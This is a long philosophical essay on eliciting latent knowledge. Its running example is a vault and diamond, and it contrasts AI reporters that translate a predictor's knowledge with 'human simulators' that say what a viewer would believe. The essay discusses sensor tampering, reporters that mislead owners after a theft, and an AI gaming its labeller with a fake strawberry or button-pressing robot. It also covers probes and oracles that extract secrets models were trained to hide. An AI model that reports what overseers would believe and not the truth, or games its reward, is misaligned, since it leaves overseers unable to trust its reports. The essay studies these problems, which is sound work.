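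The usual reply is that a procedure involves more than a sequence of states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that a mapping has to hold for what *would* have happened under other conditions, not just for a single run. A film of a working computer shows the same sequence of states as the computer, but painting over one frame does not change the next. If $s_1$ is a reading of the diamond's position, then a different position should have led to a different $s_2$ and a different answer. Overwriting the diamond variable tests this, and in the human simulator it leaves the later steps unchanged. The first set of labels is therefore wrong for that reporter, even though it fits the run on A.

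*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks whether stronger triviality arguments could survive this reply. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that suggests they can. It concerns causal abstraction, which counts a network as carrying out an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. A variable of the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an "alignment map" to translate between the network's state and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

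In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. With powerful maps, randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of interventions. Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but they see no principled way to choose this restriction, since some networks seem to store information non-linearly.

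One reporter can still describe a network better than the other, because the definition requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs for the inputs under study. If those inputs include D, a network that answers "no" can't match the human simulator, whatever map we use. The result casts doubt on claims about *how* a network reaches answers that both algorithms would give, as with inputs A to C or the vault whose camera no one can fool.

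Even there, a very complicated map ought to make us suspicious. Suppose we can match a network to the direct translator only by using a map that itself computes the diamond's location from raw numbers. Then the map is performing the translator's computation, and it would be odd to credit the network with it. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the map's complexity does seem to reflect something about the network. If a short map matches a reporter to one procedure and only an enormous map matches it to the other, it is reasonable to say that the reporter follows the first. If both maps are about equally complicated, there may be no fact about which it follows. These cases differ in degree, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify where to draw a line.

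### A difference that no one can detect

Even a definite difference might be too hard to detect. Christiano discussed this possibility for the predictor in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* ARC had started to look for ways to tell whether a diamond appears in the forecast for the normal reason, an approach described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. This would let an owner reject a suspicious plan without a translator, but it works only if there is a practical way to tell the reasons apart.

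Christiano's best example of how it might fail comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$ and seeing whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. The prime 563 passes because it has no smaller factors other than 1. The two numbers pass for different reasons, and we can't tell from the test result which reason applies.

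There is a fact about whether 561 is prime, and the Rabin–Miller test can detect it better than the Fermat test can. To test $n$, it looks for a number whose square leaves the remainder 1 when divided by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the only such numbers below $n$ are 1 and $n - 1$. For 561, the test can start with $a = 2$ and find 67, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, which proves that 561 isn't prime. But people used the Fermat test long before they had a good way to catch its mistakes, and Christiano sees no obvious way to get from one test to the other automatically. In the same way, gradient descent might find a predictor that relies on two mechanisms without finding a way to tell them apart.

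He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can distinguish. Still, he put the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, partly because such a sweeping claim about all circuits would be surprising and a failure to find counterexamples is not strong evidence for it. ARC has since changed direction. *Competing with sampling*, by an ARC researcher, describes the more specific goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random samples.

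Christiano's example raises two possibilities. The first is that the predictor can't distinguish a real diamond from a false feed, in which case, as Christiano says, it in some sense doesn't know which it is forecasting. A direct translator would then have nothing to translate, and D would no longer be a divergence case, because that requires the predictor to represent the truth. The vault would still be in danger, but because the predictor couldn't detect the theft. The second possibility is that the predictor does represent the theft but we can't identify the reporter's procedure, as with the obfuscated simulator. In that case the reporter is a human simulator whether or not anyone could ever find out, just as 561 was composite before anyone factorised it.

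### Finding a truth signal in real models

Experiments on language models suggest that the difference is fairly easy to find in some simple settings. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight existing models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

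They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to say, because the two are the same on those questions. Bob's questions separate the two targets, much as D and E separate the two reporters.

The researchers measured success by the chance that a probe gives a true case a higher score than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Bob's questions, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probes scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that follows Bob and 0.87 for one that follows the truth,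 which is about 75% of the gap. The researchers also built a detector using only Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to output. This gives some support to ARC's idea of favouring reporters that read early variables, and Mallen and colleagues similarly chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. But their models had learned both the correct answers and Bob's, so there was a truth signal to find, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. A human simulator's errors come from a whole model of what people would infer, and might be much harder to separate from the truth.

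In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles are closer to ARC's reporter than a probe is, since one oracle can answer many kinds of question. The team used four base models and about a million training examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions such as whether a statement is true, and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage.

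The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another set, the models follow a hidden instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A model's activations can therefore contain information that the model has learned not to reveal but that another model can put into words.

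An oracle might also succeed by reconstructing the text that the model had read and then answering as any reader would, which would make it resemble a human simulator. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle about things like the person's favourite food. Reconstructing the text wouldn't have helped, because it didn't contain the answer. The oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

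Those correct answers must have drawn on something besides the text, but most of the answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess and are not trained to express uncertainty. An oracle also does not show how it reached its answer. Because it is itself a trained reporter, researchers would have to intervene on the oracle's own computation to find out whether it read a particular answer from the model's state or reconstructed what a reader would say.

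## What the training labels were about

An experiment inside the network might show that a reporter works out what a viewer would believe. The owner could then complain that this wasn't its job, because she trained it to report on the diamond. Her complaint depends on a standard for what the reporter should have done. The reporter's training history might provide that standard, but its answers and computation do not.

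In case A, the diamond sits in the room and the camera forms an image of it. A person watches the video, concludes that the diamond is there and records "yes". Gradient descent then changes the weights to make "yes" a likelier answer. The chain runs

$$\text{diamond} \to \text{camera image} \to \text{human judgement} \to \text{label} \to \text{weight update}.$$

Case C rules out the image as the target. The diamond, the judgement and the label agree in every labelled case, so training could have taught the reporter to track any of them.

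According to the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts Jerry Fodor's objection that a dog affects someone's brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, so it is unclear why the state should represent the dog and not the light. Like the simple dispositional theory, the causal theory also leaves no room for mistakes. If someone takes crumpled paper for a cat, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, then on this theory her "cat" state represents crumpled paper too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that philosophers brought in history partly to allow for such mistakes.

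### Frogs, flies and magnets

Teleological theories tie what a state represents to its function, usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. A diseased pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured pineal glands for doing so. Likewise, a state can have the function of registering cats and sometimes fail to. Several of these theories count learning as a form of selection, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, whose weights get their function from their role in lowering the loss.

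The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. A passing fly is an insect, a meal and a small dark moving thing, and these nearly always came together in the ponds where frogs evolved. If the frog snaps at a pellet, it is therefore unclear whether it has made a mistake or correctly detected a small dark moving thing. It is also unclear how far back in the causal chain the thing it detects lies. The fly affects the frog only through light and a retinal image, so selection for detecting flies was also selection for detecting that image. The vault mainly raises this second question, since the diamond and the judgement are different links in one causal chain.

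Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another if, in local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began ringing them. In the labelled cases, the reporter's "yes" indicates equally that the diamond is there and that a human would conclude it is. A flawless false feed would lead a human to that conclusion without the diamond being there, just as a squirrel would ring the doorbell without a visitor being there.

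Dretske saw the difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. These guide them down towards magnetic north, into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's own magnets then give a false indication if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and selection favoured both at once. Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that its state could not represent a fixed list of nearer signals instead.

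For the vault, this would mean adding a scale under the pedestal, then a laser, and so on, with people using each new instrument to label new cases. Each instrument adds a route from the diamond to the labels, but every route passes through human judgement. The remedy therefore rules out the idea that the labels were about the instruments' readings, but not the idea that they were about the judgement. Barry Loewer also pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list of routes does close. A reporter's learning likewise ends when its developers fix the weights.

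On Ruth Millikan's account, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses its visual state, and in the past this helped frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state represents frog food. What the reporter's answers represent would likewise depend on their user. During training, the only user is the scoring procedure, which rewards a match with the label. The owner, who later uses the answers to choose plans, benefits only if the diamond stays. Training on labels alone doesn't select for that benefit, but if developers rented out twenty reporters and kept copying only those whose vaults passed a yearly inspection by hand, that history would support the view that the answers represent whether the diamond is there.

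A frog also can't catch food it can't see, so critics ask whether Millikan's condition includes the light and the retinal image. The same question applies to the reporter. Its "yes" in A earned a reward because the diamond was there, the camera worked and the human drew the right conclusion. If the content includes all of that, the reporter's target is the "both" rule, which gives "yes" only if the diamond is in the room and the human would think so.

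Karen Neander's theory gives perceptual states the content of whatever they have the function of responding to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that for the frog this is a small, dark, moving object. Neander excludes the retinal image because the frog responds to it as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Her theory doesn't carry over well to the vault. The reporter doesn't detect the diamond through the human's judgement, because it reads the predictor's state and never sees the judgement on the case at hand. Nor does the diamond's final position cause the answer, since the predictor makes its forecast from the plan and the start of the video. The answer and the diamond's position have common causes, which is enough for Dretske but not for a theory that requires the represented feature to cause the state. Neander also restricts her account to low-level,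 non-conceptual cognition, as Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, so a question about a diamond in a vault lies outside it.

Shea (2018) starts from the tasks a system performs, meaning outcomes that it reaches reliably in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised. A state represents the condition it correlates with when that correlation explains how the system performs the task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a language model's outcome as successful if, during training, outcomes of its kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produced it.

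For the reporter, that outcome is matching the label, and both reporters do this. The direct translator uses a variable that correlates with the diamond, while the human simulator computes something that correlates with the judgement. Shea's approach can therefore give their states different contents, but it does so based on how each reporter works, which the labels did not determine.

### Pointing at a strawberry

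Yudkowsky (2016) describes the choice between links in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry on the website Arbital. An AI must learn what a strawberry is so that it can put one on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of its webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The trainers want to point the AI to the strawberry, but they can only do so through her classification and her button press. Later the AI might earn a positive label by making a plastic strawberry that fools her or a small robot that presses the button.

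Yudkowsky argues that concepts further along the chain should fit the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button for a scarf, neither strawberries nor her opinion of the scarf explains the label, but "whatever gets the button pressed" does. Experiments also favour the later concepts. If an AI shows her the plastic strawberry to find out whether the label means "strawberry" or "looks like a strawberry to her", she will press the button.

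He considers making the algorithm look for a simple relation between strawberries and button presses that doesn't pass through a model of the person. He worries that the AI's concept of a strawberry might come to include properties so complicated that they amount to a model of her psychology. The concept would then seem to be about the fruit, but anything that fools her would still count as a strawberry.

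A similar argument supports treating the judgement as the reporter's target. The judgement is the nearest event in the chain that has any bearing on diamonds, and all the labels came from it. Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since people did produce them by watching the video and drawing conclusions.

But if nearness is what counts, the recorded label has a better claim than the judgement, because it comes later. Many language models are trained with a further step, in which developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings and then use its output as the reward. By the same reasoning, a reporter trained that way would be about the reward model's output. Anyone who stops at the judgement therefore needs a reason other than nearness. The argument from better fit also depends on at least one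 label being wrong, as does the theorem on evaluator mistakes. If every label is correct, the diamond fits the labels as well as anything after it does.

On the other side, the diamond explains why the judgements were right. The person concluded "yes" in A because the diamond was there and "no" in B because it was gone. She was also answering the question "Is the diamond in the room?", so her "yes" was about the diamond, not her own opinion. The trainers, too, wanted reports on the diamond. *The Pointers Problem* illustrates this kind of wish with the example of wanting other people to be happy, not just to look happy to oneself.

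These seem better reasons than nearness for saying what the reporter *should* track. But they are poor evidence of what it does track, because the trainers' intentions affected it only through the labels. If a labeller had meant "it looks that way to me" by every "yes", gradient descent would have made the same changes to the weights.

### What the labeller intended

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give intentions and surroundings a larger role. They argue that we can't find out what an AI system's outputs mean by studying its internal computation, any more than we can learn what a banknote is worth by examining its threads. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. Its "high risk" output is about high risk because its developers trained it on cases that people had labelled for risk, and scored it on how well its outputs matched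 those labels. Cappelen and Dever call this anchoring and model it on Kripke's account of names, in which an initial naming ties a name to a thing.

They leave open what the anchor is. It could be the property that all the cases with the same label in fact share, or the property that the labeller, a programmer called Pat, intended to mark. If Pat mislabels three safe borrowers as risky, the first version may anchor the program to "high risk or one of those three people". If Pat invents some of the applicants, there is no independent fact about whether they are risky. All they share may be that Pat thinks they would be risky, which is very close to the human simulator's target. In the vault, the "yes" cases share both the diamond and the judgement, so on the first version either could be the anchor. On the second version, the anchor is the diamond.

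To choose between versions, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson and prefer whichever gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. If the reporter is a direct translator, the owner learns more by taking its answers to be about the diamond, since she can find out what she would conclude by watching the video herself. If it is a human simulator, the choice depends on how common false feeds are in her neighbourhood. If they are very rare, she may still learn more by taking "yes" to be about the diamond and accepting an occasional error, but she may not if skilled thieves are common. The same simulator's answers could then be about diamonds in one town and about human opinion in another. Cappelen and Dever accept this sort of dependence, and in their own example what SmartCredit represents can vary with the number of bitcoin speculators among the applicants.

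This is a reasonable account of how to interpret a reporter whose behaviour we already know. An owner who doesn't know how her reporter would answer in D can't apply the principle, because she can't tell which interpretation would give her more knowledge.

### One history, two reporters

In a footnote about a program that detects stop signs, Cappelen and Dever observe that two systems trained on the same data, by a method that involves chance, can classify new cases differently. They conclude that the systems are detecting different, possibly radically different, properties. Yet if the trainers' intention settles what a system is about, both systems are about stop signs.

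There is no contradiction here if we separate the job training gave a system from what the system ended up doing. Suppose developers train a reporter twice on cases A, B and C, with different random starting weights, and get a direct translator the first time and a human simulator the second. The diamonds, judgements, labels and intentions are the same both times. If these determine a target, it is the same for both reporters, so the target can't be what makes one a translator and the other a simulator.

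The target does supply the standard of correctness that dispositions lack. The reporter that would answer "no" for 97 flawless false feeds and "yes" for three makes three mistakes if its job is to report on the diamond, but 97 if its job is to report what a human would conclude. If the diamond is the target, the simulator from the second run resembles the diseased pineal gland, because its function is to report on the diamond but it would fail every time in D.

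A story by Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how far a function and a mechanism can diverge. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, but a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, and she accepts this result. Pietroski thinks it represents red, because if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly go to it.

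Both facts about the kimu are true, whichever of them is right about the word "represents". The state spread because it helped the kimu escape the snorf, and the red flag shows what triggers it. D plays the same role for the reporter as the flag does for the kimu. Developers might have kept a human simulator because the vaults it served kept their diamonds, but it would still answer "yes" after a thief had taken a diamond while the feed looked flawless.

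A complete training record does show which reporter the developers got, since it includes the starting weights and every update, but only because we could calculate the final weights from it, and the owner already has those. Training also strengthened different connections in the two runs, but the same labels rewarded both sets, so this doesn't show that training selected them for different things. We would identify the difference between them by examining what each connection does.

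Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is an exact duplicate of a person, created by a freak accident. Because he has no evolutionary history, his states represent nothing on evolutionary versions of the teleological theory. *The Concept of Representation in ML* treats this as a challenge to those theories. A random number generator might, by an astronomical fluke, produce a direct translator's weights. Connected to the same predictor, this reporter would read the same variables and answer "no" in D, so it would be a direct translator by ARC's definition. It would have no function, and nothing in its history would make any answer a mistake. The owner would still be better off relying on it than on a human simulator that developers had trained with the best intentions.

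### Describing the evaluator

In ordinary training, the input doesn't include information about how good the judgement behind a label was. The descriptions of evaluators in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* supply this information. When developers use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data.

One of its two experiments concerned political bias. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and included a description naming the viewpoint in each prompt. They then tested the model with a description that was absent from training, "unbiased". An AI judge rated it even-handed on 64.8% of pairs of opposing prompts, compared with 49.8% for models trained without descriptions and 49.4% for models trained with shuffled ones. The original model scored 82.0% before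 this training, so the descriptions prevented only part of the damage from the biased data. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training responses, and the researchers treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

The addition experiment described earlier is more like the vault example because its answers are true or false. The reward for approving a wrong sum equaled the evaluator's suggestibility $s$, which the prompt gave as a percentage of 1.5.

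| Suggestibility $s$ | Description in the prompt | Reward for rejecting a wrong sum | Reward for approving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (test only) | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.35 | 90% | 1 | 1.35 |

Training used values of $s$ spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, so rejecting a wrong sum received more reward than approving it in half the range and less in the other half. Because $s$ averaged 1, a model without the description received the same average reward either way. The original model approved 47.4% of wrong sums, and training without descriptions hardly changed this. The improvement with descriptions is therefore real, but it doesn't show that descriptions can overcome feedback that consistently favours the wrong answer.

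*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* makes the labels about the verdict of the evaluator in the prompt. Training rewarded the model for rejecting a wrong sum when $s$ was 0.6 and for approving the same sum when $s$ was 1.35, so a model that attended only to the arithmetic would have missed some of the reward. At $s = 0$, the verdict that earns the most reward is always the true one. The method relies on describing an evaluator whose verdict coincides with the truth, rather than trying to separate the two.

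A strict evaluator is enough for one-digit sums, but in case D a strict human who saw only the video and the plan would still say "yes". Developers would instead have to describe someone who knows where the diamond is, and the model would have to use the predictor's diamond variable to work out that person's verdict. Cases A, B and C can't show whether it has learned to do this.

The researchers discuss a related difficulty. A model might accept the description as true, or it might use the description to identify, from its own knowledge of the world, the evaluators its developers really employ. In the second case, a model told that no camera can fool the evaluator could still predict the verdict of the usual staff, whom a false feed does fool, and answer "yes" in D. The researchers expect models to take descriptions at face value to some extent, but are uncertain about this.

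## Many translations of the same internal states

In the vault cases, the predictor's diamond variable was labeled, so there seemed to be one right way to translate the predictor's terms into human ones. The numbers inside a real network have no labels. If two translations of those numbers into human words were equally correct, "direct translator" would not pick out a single reporter, even for someone who knew every weight and the full training history.

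### Relabelling everything at once

Quine's proxy functions give a general method for making rival dictionaries. A proxy function pairs every object with another object, its proxy. In one of his examples, each thing's proxy is its cosmic complement, the whole universe apart from that thing. We then take "rabbit" to apply to the complements of rabbits and "furry" to the complements of furry things. "This rabbit is furry" is true on the new reading exactly when it is true on the old one, as is every other sentence. A proxy function adjusts all expressions together, whereas the rival linguist in the "gavagai" case had to adjust them one after another.

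The recipe also works inside a network. Suppose the predictor has three items: item 1 for the diamond, item 2 for the pedestal and item 3 for the thief. Each item has a switch that is on if that thing will be in the room when the plan ends. In case A, the switches for items 1 and 2 are on and the switch for item 3 is off.

| Expression | Usual dictionary | Relabelled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "The diamond" | Item 1 | Item 2 |
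| "The pedestal" | Item 2 | Item 3 |
| "The thief" | Item 3 | Item 1 |
| "Is in the room" (case A) | Items 1 and 2 | Items 2 and 3 |

People who understand case A accept that the diamond and the pedestal are in the room and that the thief is not. These sentences are true under both dictionaries. In the second, for example, "the diamond" stands for item 2, and "is in the room" now applies to item 2.

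To see why this always works, write $I(n)$ for the item that a name $n$ stands for, $I(P)$ for the set of items that a predicate $P$ applies to, and $\pi$ for the relabelling, which here moves item 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Because $\pi$ never sends two items to the same place,

$$\pi(I(n)) \in \pi(I(P)) \iff I(n) \in I(P).$$

Sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "every" keep their truth values too. Three items can be relabelled in 3! = 6 ways, including the one that changes nothing, and no accepted sentence can rule out any of them.

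Hilary Putnam used a similar trick in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world. His "Models and Reality" (1980) contains a more ambitious argument that doesn't need a correct interpretation as a starting point. It concerns an ideal theory, one that is consistent and fits every observation anyone could make. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory in standard (first-order) logic is true of some collection of objects. If one such collection is infinite, there are others of every infinite size. We can therefore choose one as large as the world, pair its members one-to-one with real things, and let the theory's words refer to those things. The theory is then true of the world, so it seems an ideal theory could not be false.

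A complete relabelling doesn't change the reporter's answers, so the owner of the vault has no reason to care which dictionary the reporter uses. In case D, for example, only the pedestal's switch is on. Under the relabelled dictionary, "the diamond" stands for item 2 and "is in the room" applies only to item 3 in this case, so the answer is still "no". The owner gets the same warning under all six dictionaries, though there may be no fact about which one the reporter uses.

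Suppose instead that only the names can be reassigned, and "is in the room" always applies to the items whose switches are on. There are still six ways to assign the three names, but only two of them fit case A, the usual one and the one that swaps the diamond with the pedestal. Case B rules out the swap, because the diamond is gone and the pedestal is still there. Two labelled cases are then enough to determine the dictionary. The owner should worry about dictionaries that agree with the usual one in every labelled case but give a different answer in D.

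### Training as a search for an interpretation

*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* (c.trout, Alignment Forum, 4 November 2022) applies this part of logic to ELK. It treats the human's answers as a set of sentences, $\Gamma$, and the predictor's network as the source of the objects those sentences could be about. In this picture, a translator is a dictionary that maps the names and predicates of human language to parts of the network, and gradient descent searches for a dictionary that makes $\Gamma$ true.

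Many dictionaries may do so. The intended one maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled one might map it to the representation of eggs. Human translators can learn from phrases that speakers of both languages have matched up, whereas here all the feedback comes from the human side, and the predictor cannot correct a bad translation. c.trout expects scrambled dictionaries to become more common as the network grows relative to $\Gamma$. Wrong labels can favour scrambled dictionaries, just as they favour the human simulator.

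Scrambled dictionaries can rely on accidental correlations or on isomorphisms, which are exact matches of structure. More labels should eventually expose the correlations, and c.trout thinks they would probably expose most supposed isomorphisms too, since few things in nature match perfectly. The three-item example is an exception. Its relabelling matches exactly, so no label will ever expose it, but that kind of scrambling doesn't change any answers.

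Correct answers to new questions can also be weaker evidence than they seem. A dictionary that makes every sentence in $\Gamma$ true also makes true everything that follows logically from $\Gamma$. So if a scrambled dictionary makes "the diamond is in the room" and "everything in the room is in the building" true, a reporter using it will correctly answer, without further training, that the diamond is in the building.

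Each run of the predictor has its own internal state and its own labelled answers, so training is really a search for many interpretations, one for each run. This complication appears only in a footnote, and c.trout doesn't think it affects the argument. But it raises the question of whether a reporter must translate internal states the same way in every run, since the most striking reporter in the post translates them differently from run to run.

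### Dictionaries chosen to fit the answer

c.trout calls a translator honest if it never tampers with the truth values that the predictor gives to sentences. By this definition, a reporter can be both an honest translator and a human simulator. The "second-hand simulator" described earlier is an example, since it uses the predictor's own model of people to look up what the human will conclude. Penalising reporters that rely on a small part of the network might not rule it out, because the predictor's model of people could be spread across the network, or the reporter could process other parts without using the results. To c.trout, this problem doesn't seem fundamental, partly because not every predictor will contain a model of people.

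A stranger reporter, the "Gödelizer", works out what the human would say, then finds an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. The name refers to Gödel's theorem, but a single yes/no question needs only a simpler construction. In the three-item example, the pedestal's switch is always on and the thief's is always off, because the thief has left or never came. A Gödelizer can take "the diamond" to mean the pedestal's item whenever the human would say "yes", and the thief's item whenever the human would say "no".

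| Case | Switches on | Human would conclude | Item chosen for "the diamond" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Diamond, pedestal | Yes | Pedestal | Yes |
| B and C | Pedestal | No | Thief | No |
| D | Pedestal | Yes | Pedestal | Yes |
| E | Diamond, pedestal | No | Thief | No |

Every answer is true on the dictionary that produced it, and every answer is also the human simulator's.

It is hard to see why training would produce a reporter that simulates the human and then does extra work to reach the same answer. c.trout admits that the example sounds contrived, but suggests that a network might learn to generate suitable interpretations without explicitly learning to simulate the teacher. The task is easier than a logician's because the Gödelizer can use a new interpretation for every sentence. A penalty on computation time might push it to reuse one interpretation for all questions about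 a single state, though c.trout thinks making it use only one throughout would be difficult. The post reports no experiments, so we can only guess how likely any of this is.

The post's main claim is that guaranteeing honest translation would not solve ELK. Whether that is right depends on what we require of the dictionary. If a reporter may choose a new dictionary for each case, then any reporter counts as honest, even one that answers by tossing a coin, because for each answer there is some dictionary that makes it true.

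Suppose instead that one rule has to connect the predictor's states with human sentences in every case. That excludes the Gödelizer in the table, which changes what "the diamond" stands for to suit the answer, but it doesn't exclude the human simulator. The forecast video and the actions are part of the predictor's state, so a fixed rule can map each state to the situation a human would consider most likely after seeing them, and evaluate every sentence in that situation. "Not", "and" and "or" work normally because it is a single complete situation. The result is a consistent interpretation of human language under which "the diamond is in the room" is true in D.

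The sentence "The diamond can be gone while people believe it is there", which humans accept, does not rule out this interpretation, because the interpretation also changes the meaning of "people believe". Under this interpretation, the sentence is true of any case where the human watching would conclude that somebody else, such as a night guard, had been fooled.

Requiring honesty helps only if the translator must also use the right dictionary. With the right dictionary, an honest translator answers "no" in D, because the predictor represents the theft. ARC's definition of the direct translator includes this requirement, so c.trout's claim is correct about a weaker translator than the one ARC wants. These examples blur the definitions, but the reporters still work differently. If a researcher overwrote the diamond variable in case A and held the video fixed, the Gödelizer would still choose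 the pedestal's item and answer "yes".

### Natural properties

David Lewis, in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), accepted that almost any theory could be true of almost any sufficiently large world if an interpretation only had to make the theory's sentences true. He concluded that interpretations must meet a further condition, an idea he credited to G. H. Merrill. Lewis called properties natural if they mark real similarities between things. Mass and charge are perfectly natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties. Being green is more natural than being grue, and being a cat is more natural than Putnam's contrived property that happens to apply to cherries. The best interpretation balances the naturalness of the properties it assigns against how well it fits what speakers say.

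In the vault example, Lewis's naturalness favours the diamond over a human's opinion about it. Defining "the diamond is in the room" in physical terms requires describing a crystal of carbon and its location. Defining "a human who saw this video would conclude that the diamond is in the room" also requires describing how a human brain responds to the video. Lewis's naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, whereas ARC's complexity penalty measures how hard it is to translate from the predictor's own terms. If the predictor already has a variable for human opinion, the second definition may be shorter in those terms.

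Putnam's general reply to such proposals was that any further condition is "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "Our words refer to natural properties" to what we believe. A relabelling can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with everything else, so the new sentence will be true on the scrambled interpretation too. Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the condition, which requires an interpretation to actually assign natural properties to our words, rather than to make a sentence about naturalness true.

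Lewis seems to be right that a condition on interpretations isn't one more sentence to interpret, and the same difference appears in training. Developers could add the question "Are you using the intended dictionary?" to the labelled cases, with the answer "yes". Every reporter would learn to say "yes", so the developers would only have added another sentence for the reporter to fit. A penalty on how the reporter computes its answers is different, because the reporter can't satisfy it by giving a particular answer.

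Someone could still doubt that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Goodman's explanation of why we prefer "green" doesn't require that. Even if Lewis is right about reference, that wouldn't make gradient descent find the natural dictionary, because nobody has a training penalty that measures naturalness.

### The history and structure of the predictor's terms

c.trout suggests using the history of the predictor's terms, much as Kripke used the history of names to explain what they refer to. Developers could watch for the moment when a new term appears in the predictor. If they knew that the next stage of training was about cats, they could look for a circuit that recognises cats and then follow it as the network changed. The reporter would receive earlier states of each part of the network, its own earlier interpretations of them, and the data used before and after.

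This would help with scrambled dictionaries, since a circuit that formed during training on cats is unlikely to represent eggs. It helps less with the vault, because if the predictor learned about diamonds from videos, a circuit that formed then could represent either diamonds or pictures of them. A circuit can also take on a new role later, and c.trout acknowledges that a predictor's concepts may go through upheavals like scientific revolutions.

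The tracking is part of a larger proposal to train the reporter on answers from researchers who study the insides of networks. As c.trout concedes, the reporter would copy the researchers' systematic mistakes. It might also learn to simulate the researchers, which would bring back the original problem, only with better-informed humans.

In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski considers using structure to identify what a predictor represents. If a model of a hurricane works like a scale model, changing the air pressure in one part of it should have effects that match those in a real hurricane. To find where the predictor represents a hurricane, we would then look for a computation with the same pattern of causes and effects as the human's model. Demski objects that reasoning doesn't always run in the same direction as the events it is about, as when we infer a past event from later evidence.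 According to c.trout, matching structure isn't enough even when the directions agree, because a model of the solar system with its labels removed could pass for a model of an atom.

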